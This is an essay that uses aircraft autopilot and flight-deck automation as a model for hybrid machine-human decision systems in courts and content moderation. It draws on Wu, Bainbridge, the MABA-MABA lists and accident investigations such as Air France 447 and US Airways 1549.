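# Dividing decisions between machines and people: the aircraft autopilot as a model

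## The idea: machines for routine cases, people for hard ones

In a hybrid decision system, a machine decides some cases by itself and a person decides others. Social media companies remove forbidden posts this way, and airlines have long used something similar in flight. Organizations usually build these systems because they face more decisions than their skilled people can make, and most of the decisions are easy. The machine takes the routine cases, meaning the ones its designers let it settle without a person, and people take the hard ones.

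In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), the law professor Tim Wu described a likely future in which software decides a court's routine cases and people decide the hard ones. Software can make billions of decisions in the time a court takes to make one, but a program that follows rules blindly will sometimes produce absurd results. Wu also thought that people with a serious grievance would more readily accept a ruling from a person who had heard them out. He wanted a mixture of the two, and cited flying as one that already worked. Computers now control the plane for most of the flight, while the crew handles sensitive, difficult and emergency situations.

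Wu therefore argued that anyone writing software to do the work of courts should be "aiming for the autopilot, not the self-driving car". A self-driving car is meant to replace the driver, while an autopilot, which moves an aircraft's controls to hold or reach a chosen path, leaves a pilot in the seat. He advised courts to let software handle routine motions, and perhaps even frivolous lawsuits, and to spend the time saved on cases that need a judge. He thought the existing use of software in bail and sentencing was exactly backward, because those decisions weigh so heavily on the people they concern.

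In Wu's essay, cases can be hard for different reasons. Some are hard only because the software lacks the context. A woman who writes that she is going to kill her husband is usually just annoyed with him, but a program that takes her literally will report a death threat. Other cases would be hard for a good judge too, because no rule applies, the rules conflict, or following them would lead to an indefensible result. Wu borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a court refuses on moral principle to let an heir who murdered his grandfather inherit, although no rule tells it to refuse. A case can also be hard because so much is at stake. Wu found it difficult to imagine a fully automatic death sentence, even from a program that had proved more reliable than a jury.

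Cases of missed context become rarer as software improves, and they have become much rarer since 2019, when Wu could describe the available software as able to follow rules and copy patterns and not much else. A current language model will seldom misunderstand the annoyed wife. Better software helps less with a clash of values or a grave penalty, because people may still want a person to decide even when a program is accurate and sure of its answer. How long they will want this is an open question, as Wu knew. He asked whether judges are more like travel agents, whom the public gave up without much regret, or more like spouses. Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, had already predicted something close to the travel agent outcome, that people will come to accept a program if it writes good opinions and costs less. Wu thought Volokh overstated the point but conceded that acceptance depends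 heavily on the quality of the decisions.

### Lists of who does what best

Engineers had asked a version of Wu's question almost seventy years earlier, about air traffic control. In 1951 a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote a report for the American board planning new air-navigation equipment, comparing the abilities of people and machines. People were better at detecting faint signals (the eye can pick out the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night), recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant piece, reasoning from instances to a general principle, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at speed and power, repetitive work, computation, holding information briefly and then erasing it cleanly, and doing many things at once. The psychologists had evidence on speed from an experiment in which researchers blindfolded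 and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took about a second and a half to begin moving the controls, and an automatic pilot would have responded much sooner.

Engineers later nicknamed this kind of comparison MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Wu's proposal, which assigns repetitive work to machines and judgement to people, recognisably descends from it.

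The 1951 report was more careful than its reputation suggests. It warned that it could not foresee what machines engineers would learn to build. The warning was justified, since people are no longer so clearly better than machines at reasoning from instances and recognising patterns. By 1962 Fitts had recognised that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function well enough to model it, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it too. The list therefore reflects gaps in our understanding as much as fixed human abilities.

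The report also warns against relying on people to monitor machines, which is how the autopilot is popularly pictured. It considers four designs: full automation, automation with a human monitor who must step in if the machine goes wrong, machines with people performing certain critical functions, and people in charge with better tools. It describes the monitor's job as one of the worst possible for staying alert and concludes that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

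Law and policy have mostly used the list without the warning. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the result "the MABA-MABA trap". A lawmaker notices that an algorithm is inflexible, adds a person because people are flexible, and expects to get the strengths of both. In the good version, which is roughly Wu's, the algorithm quickly decides the easy cases and leaves the slower human time for the rest. But the weaknesses can also combine. A slow person can hold up the fast machine, a biased person can make its decisions less consistent, or the machine can run too fast for anyone to make an informed decision.

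Their clearest illustration is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The staff's actions uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to mechanical failures and to an instrument that showed a valve closed when it was open. The plant also had no instrument to measure whether water covered the core. A list of what people and machines do well would not have revealed the danger, which came from the interaction between the staff and the equipment. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision. They criticize regulators for writing rules for the person and neglecting the system around that person.

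"Automating a decision" is too coarse a description, because a decision involves several stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On a platform that screens posts, for example, software may gather and analyse every post, since no staff could read them all. It may also decide on its own to block a known terrorist video, but leave the decision about a doubtful joke to an employee and then carry out the employee's ruling. The person's part therefore changes from post to post within one "automated" system. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

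### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation changes the operator's work, and anyone who recommends the autopilot as a model has to answer it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It argues that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but designers make mistakes too, and they cannot automate everything. Operators are therefore left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support.

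Two jobs remain after that. The operator must watch the automatic system, and must take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, and the output settles quickly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like a novice. Operators also need more skill than on an ordinary day when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.

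Taking over also requires knowledge. People most easily remember what they use often, and an operator who never runs the plant rarely uses what the training course taught. Operators also keep a mental picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act without it. She also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never acquire.

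Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when almost nothing happens on a display. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible for a more serious reason. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

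She concluded that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper draws its argument from earlier studies of operators and reports no experiment of its own. Later support has come partly from accidents. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a retired member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, found the same problems in accidents that happened decades after Bainbridge described them. Because investigators see the takeovers that failed and rarely the ones that went smoothly, his evidence is good for showing that the mechanism is real but poor for estimating how often it does harm.

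Wu and Bainbridge disagree fairly sharply. Wu counts the removal of easy work as a gain because it gives judges their time back. Bainbridge thinks the easy work also kept the operator fit for the hard work. Each may be right about a different sort of job.

### A running task or a separate case

Bainbridge wrote that a system can shut itself down where stopping the process is simple and cheap. She said problems arise when somebody must stabilise a process while it runs, such as an aircraft in the air.

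Flying requires continuous control, so a pilot who takes over from the autopilot takes over a task already under way. If the autopilot disconnects while an airliner is cruising, the aircraft keeps flying, and a pilot must control it from whatever height, speed and attitude it has at that instant. This transfer of control in mid-task is called a handover, and every step in Bainbridge's argument applies to it. The pilot immediately needs both an up-to-date understanding of the flight and manual flying skills.

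Courts and content moderation use a different method, case sorting. The work arrives as separate cases, and the machine settles some and sends the others to a person. Sending a case on is a referral, and the person who decides it is a reviewer. Wu described a working example in an interview with Andy Fitch. Facebook's software recognises Al Qaeda videos and child pornography and blocks them before they appear. An offensive joke like "Kill all the men" goes up, and if someone complains, the matter can pass through a series of appeals until it reaches a human being who acts as judge. The joke doesn't change while it waits for a ruling, so the reviewer has time to read the rest of the conversation or ask a colleague.

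Rebecca Crootof, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, had made this point in an earlier reply to Wu, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (2019). She observed that judging differs from piloting an aircraft because a court can pause a proceeding until someone has fixed the fault. Courts also don't need the superhuman speed that makes human supervisors useless in high-frequency trading. She separated two ways of bringing software into a court. In a tiered system, the software rules on minor matters and a dissatisfied party can appeal to a judge, which makes it a hybrid decision system. In an assisted system, the software works like a law clerk and the judge still decides everything, though a judge who trusts the software too much may come close to letting it decide.

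Delay can do harm, since a threat stays online while it sits in the queue and a defendant may wait in a cell. Some individual cases, such as a live broadcast of an assault, are as urgent as any cockpit handover. But most reviewers have minutes or days where a pilot may have seconds, so they can learn about a case after it arrives, which removes a good part of Bainbridge's difficulty. Even with more time, reviewers still receive whatever the software could not manage, and may lose their feel for ordinary cases by never seeing any. Wu used an example from continuous control to recommend a design for sorting cases, and not all the lessons of the cockpit apply there.

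Case sorting also makes some mistakes harder to catch. Pilots are present for the whole flight and may notice trouble that the autopilot does not signal, but a reviewer sees only the cases that the software passes on. If the software mistakes a hard case for a routine one, it settles the case and no person looks at it unless someone affected complains. Wu called the border between machine and human decisions the linchpin of a hybrid system. He suggested drawing it on the model of certiorari, the procedure by which an appellate court such as the US Supreme Court chooses which appeals to hear, and left open whether a person, a machine or some mixture should choose.

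## What the autopilot does and what the crew does

An airliner has several automated systems, arranged in layers, and pilots give each one a different kind of instruction. Wu's account of computers controlling the plane makes the automation sound like one machine with one job.

### Four layers

The lowest layer sits between the pilot's hands and the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. On older airliners, cables ran from the cockpit to the hydraulic machinery that moves those surfaces. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the Airbus A320 or the Boeing 777, the stick or wheel sends an electrical signal to computers, which work out how far each surface should move. In *Boeing B-777*, the Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley (2001) explained that the 777's pilot moves a conventional wheel and column, and the computers add corrections the pilot has not commanded, such as compensating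 when one engine pushes harder than the other. The computers also react much faster than an alert pilot, so Boeing could make the control surfaces smaller and lighter.

These computers depend entirely on their sensors, so Boeing had them compare readings to guard against bad ones. Three altimeters measure height above the ground, and the computers use the middle reading, which excludes a single wrong one. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree, the computers ignore both.

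The next layer is envelope protection, software that stops or discourages pilots from flying too slowly, too steeply or too fast. The designers set its limits in advance, and the crew doesn't have to enter anything. The most important limit is on the angle at which the wing meets the air, because too steep an angle makes the wing lose lift, or stall. On an A320 with its systems working normally, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the computers will hold the wing short of the stalling angle. Airbus's training manual, as quoted by the pilots' reference site Code7700, also lists limits on pitch, bank, high speed and load factor, which is the force of a manoeuvre in multiples of gravity.

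An Airbus pilot normally cannot exceed these limits, but a 777 pilot can. If the pilot tries to roll the 777 too far, a motor makes the wheel much harder to turn, but a pilot who still thinks the roll is necessary can overcome the resistance. Bartley uses the term "envelope protection" only for the 777's approach and calls the stricter kind "envelope limiting". According to Airways Magazine, Boeing's 787 and 747-8 take the same approach as the 777.

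Pilots have argued about the two designs for decades. Aviation Today (1999) reported that Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted access to manoeuvres above 2.5 g. He observed that a load above 3.8 g might damage the aircraft, but that hitting a mountain would damage it more. The protection software cannot make that trade-off because its limits concern only the aircraft's own motion, not the terrain.

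The argument for the Airbus design is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once and get close to the maximum lift the wing can produce, while a Boeing pilot in the same situation has to find the limit by feel. Which design is safer therefore depends on whether crews more often need to exceed the limits or exceed them by mistake. Rogers's mountain scenario could happen, but it is little evidence of how often crews need to exceed the limits.

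Either kind of protection can be lost when enough equipment fails. Airbus (2023) says its protections survive any single failure but that some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. Bartley writes that on the 777, a total loss of air data, which includes airspeed, switches the protections off. Without protections, pilots must keep the aircraft within its limits themselves, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do over the Atlantic in 2009.

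The third layer is the autopilot and the automatic throttle, which move the controls in place of the pilot. The pilot dials a heading, an altitude and a speed into a panel. The autopilot steers to the heading and altitude, and the automatic throttle adjusts engine power to hold the speed. Each system's mode is its particular goal at a given moment.

Neither system has information about why the pilot chose a target or whether the target is sensible. An autopilot in a mode that holds a fixed rate of climb will keep trying to hold it as the aircraft slows down. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which a joint government and industry group wrote for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, includes one such accident. In 2004 the crew of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701, a regional jet, used that mode to climb to 41,000 feet, arrived with dangerously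 little energy, and crashed.

The top layer is the flight management system, an onboard computer that stores the planned route and sends targets to the autopilot. Pilots type in the route or load it automatically, and the computer uses satellites or motion sensors to track the aircraft's position along it. With this system engaged, the automation can control the aircraft from just after take-off until it reaches the runway.

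The flight management system follows a mistyped route just as it follows a correct one. Some of the holding patterns in its database, the loops that aircraft fly while they wait, are wrong, so pilots have to check them against a chart. One airline told the working group about a system that mishandled an ordinary instruction to reach a given height by a given point. After a pilot typed it in, the screen would look right at a glance, but the guidance would be wrong.

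### One ordinary flight

The two pilots divide the work into two roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by setting the autopilot's targets. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio and checklists, and cross-checks the path, the autopilot's modes and the other pilot's actions. The captain may take either role and keeps final authority in both.

People make the flight plan before departure. The airline's dispatcher and the captain agree on a route and a fuel load. One pilot enters the route into the flight management system, and the other checks it.

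The pilot flying takes off by hand, usually with the automatic throttle engaged and display cues showing where to point the nose. Pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA has approved a lower height (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). If something goes wrong on the runway, a person decides whether to stop.

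Soon afterwards the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which then moves the controls, but people still choose each new altitude. For example, a controller on the ground clears the flight to 15,000 feet, the pilot monitoring repeats the instruction over the radio, and the crew sets that altitude on the autopilot.

During cruise, the autopilot does nearly all the flying. Above 29,000 feet, where one aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above another, airlines require their pilots to use it. The crew watches the systems and deals with anything the flight plan did not cover, such as a line of storms or a passenger who falls ill.

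The flight management system calculates an efficient descent, but controllers making room for other traffic often order a different speed or altitude, or change the runway. Trained observers on ordinary flights found that pilots regularly had to switch to simpler modes, sometimes with the speed brakes extended, because the system could not easily carry out the controller's instructions. The automation saves little work at that point, since the pilots have to keep recalculating the descent.

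The pilot at the controls normally disconnects the autopilot for the landing. The crew also decides whether to land. If the aircraft arrives too fast, too high or badly lined up, the pilots can abandon the approach and climb away, a manoeuvre known as a go-around.

Crews seldom go around from an unstabilized approach. Of the approaches that observers classed as unstabilized, 87% ended in a normal landing, 10% in a safe landing outside some limit, such as touching down slightly long, and only 3% in a go-around. In 98% of those go-arounds the crew exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The high share of good landings helps explain why pilots continue, and the exceeded limits suggest that going around has difficulties of its own.

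### What observers saw on 9,155 flights

Those observers were carrying out a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained people sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record threats and errors. Their figures are in the 2013 report, which updated a 1996 FAA study. The earlier study found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what it was doing. The 2013 group included people from the FAA, Airbus, Boeing, airlines, a pilots' union and universities.

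The working group studied investigators' reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, along with 734 reports that pilots and air traffic staff made to a voluntary US scheme between 2001 and 2007. It sorted all of these into the same categories of threats, errors and design problems, and counted how often each category appeared. It also used Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) data from 9,155 flights around the world, and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

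Accident files contain only flights that went badly, and voluntary reports contain only what people chose to send in, so the group warned readers not to treat the counts from either as rates for flying in general. It had to rely on LOSA to learn about normal flights.

Only one flight in ten finished as the crew had planned it and entered it in the flight management system. A "threat" here means anything that can complicate a flight and reduce its safety margins. Adverse weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, and an aircraft malfunction on 20%.

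Many of these events were probably minor. The weather figure covers thunderstorms, icing, wind shear, turbulence and poor visibility, whether severe or mild, and a changed plan may be just a shortcut from a controller. The flights also came from airlines that took part in the audits, and pilots may behave better when observed, though an observer wouldn't affect the weather figure. Even if most flights aren't hard, the figures do mean that it is unusual for a flight to need no change of plan. This fits badly with the idea that the machine handles the ordinary flight and the crew waits for the exception.

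Investigators identified a malfunction as a factor in 15% of the accidents, but malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents, which the group treats as cases where the crew contained the problem. This suggests that pilots deal successfully with broken equipment far more often than one would think from accident reports alone, though the samples are small (15% of 26 accidents is about four) and the group selected events that involved the management of the flight path. The group complained that aviation collects very little data on what pilots do right.

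The FAA estimates that pilots use automation 90% of the time in flight, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. That figure measures how long automation is in use, so it is weak evidence about who makes the decisions.

If automation runs for 90% of a two-hour flight, it is on for 108 minutes. In that time the autopilot makes thousands of small corrections, while the crew may make only a handful of choices, such as accepting a new route, going around a storm or diverting to another airport. The machine makes nearly all the decisions if every correction counts as one, but pilots and controllers make nearly all of them if only choices about where the aircraft should go count. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the autopilot automates carrying out decisions far more than choosing them.

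Pilots have approved the targets that the automation follows during its 90%, whereas reviewers never see the cases that software settles. The FAA's estimate therefore doesn't show what share of cases a court or a platform could safely leave to software.

### When the machine takes the hard case

Automatic landing is an exception to the slogan that machines take routine cases and people take hard ones. Engineers developed it for very low visibility, and airliners have commonly had it since the 1970s. According to the working group, the conditions that require or allow an automatic landing are rare, and pilots normally prefer to land by hand. The crew therefore usually lands the aircraft in clear weather and uses the autopilot to land in thick fog.

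In fog, a landing that is too difficult for a skilled pilot to make by hand may be routine for the automatic system. The pilot has to see the runway, while the system follows radio signals, which pass through fog. Automatic landings are possible only on certain runways, where people have made the task easier for the system by installing much more ground equipment than usual. The crew still decides whether to use the system and watches it work.

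Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over a light aircraft when its pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reported that more than 2,000 aircraft had the system in June 2026.

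The system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged by itself and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

Both pilots were conscious, had put on their oxygen masks and could have taken over, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The operator's chief executive said they chose to leave the system engaged and watch it. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and they couldn't use only part of the system.

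Meanwhile the aircraft was broadcasting an automatic message that falsely reported "pilot incapacitation". The software infers the pilot's condition from a lack of response and other cues in the aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists other things the system does not take into account, including closed runways, other aircraft, people and equipment on the runway, and instructions from controllers. That day a controller made the judgements the system did not, clearing the King Air to land on any runway and telling another pilot to hold because the airport was closed.

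One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, and a King Air is much smaller than an airliner. But the design reverses Wu's division of labour, since pilots do the ordinary flying and the machine handles the emergency. The machine can do this because it has only a narrow task left, to reach a suitable runway and stop. Designers of hybrid decision systems should therefore ask whether a case is hard for the machine, which is a different question from whether it is hard for a person.

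### Failures that no checklist fitted

US Airways Flight 1549 is the best-known case for keeping pilots. It left New York's LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009 with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring. The A320 hit a flock of large birds about two minutes later, at roughly 2,800 feet, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in its 2010 report.

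Within about 12 seconds of the impact, the captain had turned on the engine ignition, said he was starting the auxiliary power unit (a generator that works without the main engines), and taken the controls. Five seconds later he asked the first officer for the checklist for losing both engines. The pilots had changed roles, and from then on the captain flew and talked to the controllers while the first officer tried to restart the engines.

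Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try several restarts. The crew completed about a third of it and never reached the instructions for landing on water. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be saved, because the cockpit had no display of how badly the birds had damaged them. Training had not prepared the crew for this situation either. The airline's simulator sessions started this failure at 25,000 feet, and at least one engine always restarted.

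The checklist included starting the auxiliary power unit, but the crew ran out of time before getting to it. The aircraft kept its electrical power and full envelope protection because the captain had already started the unit, out of order. A machine that followed the checklist in sequence would also have run out of time before reaching that step.

The captain also had to choose where to come down. The controller offered runways at LaGuardia and then at Teterboro in New Jersey, and the captain turned them down. He later explained that once he turned back to LaGuardia, he would have had nowhere else to go if he fell short. In investigators' simulator tests, pilots could reach either airport only if they turned immediately. When a pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, the attempt failed. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the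 best chance of survival, and all 155 people on board lived.

Software helped with the landing. The captain was overloaded, and in the last 200 feet the speed fell 15 to 19 knots below the displayed minimum, which allows a safe margin above the stall. The low-speed warning probably stayed silent because ground warnings took priority over it. In the last 50 feet he pulled the stick fully back. The envelope protection kept the wing from stalling, but it also damped his command, so the nose rose less than he was asking, even though the wing was still about 3.5 degrees below its maximum allowed angle to the airflow. Airbus's training had not covered this damping.

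Both sides of the argument about limits can therefore cite Flight 1549. The protection let a pilot with no attention to spare pull back as hard as he liked. It also reduced the aircraft's response to his pull just above the water, though the NTSB attributed the hard touchdown to the low speed.

Other crews have met faults that their manuals did not cover. In August 2005, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines 777 let readings from an already failed accelerometer reach the flight computers and the autopilot. The aircraft went into an upset, an unintended departure from normal flight, north-west of Perth. The 777's designers had built in the sensor comparisons that Bartley described, but these did not stop the fault. Airlines and manufacturers told the working group that failures without a procedure may be becoming more common, because modern cockpit systems are so interconnected that nobody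 can test every combination of faults.

Qantas Flight 32 is an extreme example of such a combination. On 4 November 2010 the Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines burst, and the debris damaged the structure and many systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

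This crew had plenty of procedures. The A380's monitoring system displays a message for each fault, and the blog Aircrew Buzz (2010), drawing on the preliminary investigation, reported that many messages arrived in quick succession. Two of the remaining engines were running in a degraded mode, and one hydraulic system had a fault. But each procedure dealt with one fault, and the crew had to work out what the faults together meant for landing the aircraft.

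The pilots flew a holding pattern near the airport while they worked through the messages, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. Passengers pointed out what they could see from their windows, and he found a trail of fuel about half a metre wide coming from beneath the wing. The crew finished the required actions and landed safely back in Singapore.

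Flight 1549 landed on the water about three and a half minutes after it hit the birds. The Qantas crew's aircraft could still fly, so they had time to consult one another and send someone to look.

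## How control passes from the autopilot to the pilots

The crews of US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32 could hardly doubt that something had broken. Pilots often have less information in a handover. The autopilot stops, and they have to fly the aircraft while working out why. In some accidents the pilots didn't realise they needed to take over.

### What ends automatic flight

Four kinds of event end automatic flight. On the Airbus A330, the type that Air France lost over the Atlantic in 2009, they look and sound like this:

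- A pilot decides to fly by hand and presses a button on the stick. A red warning light comes on, and a trumpet call that pilots know as the "cavalry charge" sounds briefly.
- A pilot pushes the stick hard enough to override the autopilot. The same light and trumpet call follow, and they continue until someone cancels them.
- The sensors disagree, so the computers can no longer tell which readings to use. The crew gets the same alarm, along with a series of text messages about other systems that have stopped.
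- The aircraft goes beyond a set limit, for example on how steeply it may bank. The alarm is again the same.

The alarm therefore signals that the autopilot has stopped, but not why.

The A330's autopilot can disconnect when its speed sensors disagree. The aircraft has three separate systems for measuring speed, each with its own probe. Two computers run the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, which shows crossed bars on the main display to guide the pilot's steering. Each computer compares the three speeds, discards one that strays too far from the others, and needs at least two valid speeds. If only one computer lacks two valid speeds, the autopilot it was running disconnects and the other computer takes over the throttle. If both do, the autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnect and the crossed bars disappear. The engines stay at their last power setting, and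 a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes over the thrust.

When the sensors agree again, a pilot has to press a button to get the autopilot back. The crossed bars return by themselves.

Some transfers are much less noticeable. On a Boeing 737, a pilot who pushes firmly on the control column can switch the autopilot from holding a path to following the pilot's inputs, and a small change of text on the display shows the switch. The pilot may therefore take over part of the job without meaning to.

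### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 UTC it was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, with the autopilot engaged. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The pilot flying was the less experienced of the two, with 2,936 flying hours to his colleague's 6,547.

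An A330 measures its speed with Pitot probes, small heated tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them. French investigators reconstructed the next four and a half minutes from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the seabed almost two years later:

- **2:10:05** The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The pilot flying said that he had the controls. The aircraft rolled to the right, and he moved the stick to the left and also back, which raised the nose. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.
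- **2:10:10** A stall warning sounded for about three seconds.
- **2:10:16** The pilot monitoring said that they had lost the speeds. The nose rose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.
- **2:10:36** The left-hand speed display became correct again. It read 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb.
- **2:10:51** The stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full power and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
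- **2:11:42** The captain came back. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the air was meeting the wing at more than 40 degrees.
- **2:14:28** The aircraft hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone on board died.

The computers had detected the fault quite precisely. The flight control computers normally use the middle one of the three airspeed readings and check whether it drops by more than 30 knots in a second. Airbus included this check to catch several probes icing up at once, which is what happened on this flight.

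The central display showed the crew that the autopilot and automatic throttle were off, and that the flight controls had changed to a backup behaviour with "protections lost". These were consequences of the unreliable speed readings, which no message mentioned. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the danger. The messages also replaced one another quickly, and the pilot monitoring read them out in no clear order.

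The new behaviour of the controls was hard to grasp. The protection against stalling was gone, so only the pilot's response to the warning could prevent a stall. Sideways control had become more direct, so he had to work to keep the wings level. Up-and-down control had hardly changed, and the aircraft would have stayed roughly level for a while if he had not moved the stick forward or back.

The pilots' inferences are less certain, because investigators had to work them out from a voice recording and the movements of the controls. Both pilots said within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speed display, but neither called for the procedure for unreliable speed. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but did not name an altitude or a nose angle. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall, and the pilot flying may have believed that they were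 going too fast. He heard more noise from the air, felt the aircraft shaking, and said that he had the impression of speed. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which would have been true a minute earlier.

Other signals made it harder to recognise. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The crossed bars of the flight director came and went as the speed readings changed, and just before the stall warning they returned in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called for the procedure in which the crew would have switched the bars off.

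The stall warning also had a flaw that mattered after the captain returned. The sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air need a good airflow, so the computers treated their readings as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots, and the warning went silent. The stalled aircraft was now falling so steeply that its measured speeds often dropped below 60 knots. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, only to stop when he pulled back. The investigators thought it was probably too late to recover by this stage anyway.

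The investigators found that pilots who had lost their speed readings in cruise on earlier flights had not used the emergency procedure either, so the accident can't simply be put down to a weak crew. Almost all of those earlier pilots who heard the stall warning had thought it irrelevant. They had kept their aircraft on roughly the right path, though, so no accident followed, and Airbus, Air France and the regulators took the procedure to be an adequate safeguard. On Flight 447 the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The pilots could have survived the fault by holding a normal nose angle and power setting until it passed, but neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude.

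### Problems the autopilot conceals

The Air France crew at least heard an alarm when the autopilot stopped. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) covers Flight 006 from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985, on which the autopilot stayed on too long.

The Boeing 747 was at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, at 10:12:42, the engine went out. The greater thrust on the left then pushed the nose to the right. Pilots would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left. It had to turn the wheel further as the aircraft slowed. At 10:13:43 the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply.

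The autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft slowly began to roll the other way. By 10:14:33 it was banking 23 degrees to the right. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and over the next few seconds the wheel went back to centre. By then the bank was 64 degrees. The aircraft rolled over and dropped more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds.

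The pilots thought their attitude displays, which show how the aircraft is tilted, had failed. The NTSB concluded that the displays were working and the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after he came out of cloud and could see the horizon. The forces had bent the wings permanently and torn off parts of the tail. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

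In the NTSB's account, the captain was out of the loop for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If he had been holding the wheel, he would have had to make the growing correction himself and would probably have noticed it. The turned wheel was in plain view, but pilots don't normally look at it when they scan their instruments. His training had recommended disconnecting the autopilot when an engine failed.

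Leaving an autopilot on after a failure can be reasonable, because it gives the crew time to deal with the fault. The Emergency Autoland flight near Denver went well partly because the pilots did this. But while the 747's autopilot gave the captain time, it was using up the control available to it, and no alarm sounded when it reached its limit. The handover was formally the captain's choice, but he made it without knowing what he was about to take over.

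### A mode that no longer controls speed

A crew can also lose track of which jobs the automation is doing. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes a Boeing 777's approach to San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The crew had let the aircraft get too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. Because the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

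Pulling the levers back also switched the automatic throttle to a mode called "hold", in which it does not control speed. None of the pilots in the cockpit noticed. The pilot flying had deliberately taken over the steering, but he had also taken over responsibility for the speed without meaning to. For the rest of the approach, neither the pilots nor the automatic throttle controlled the speed.

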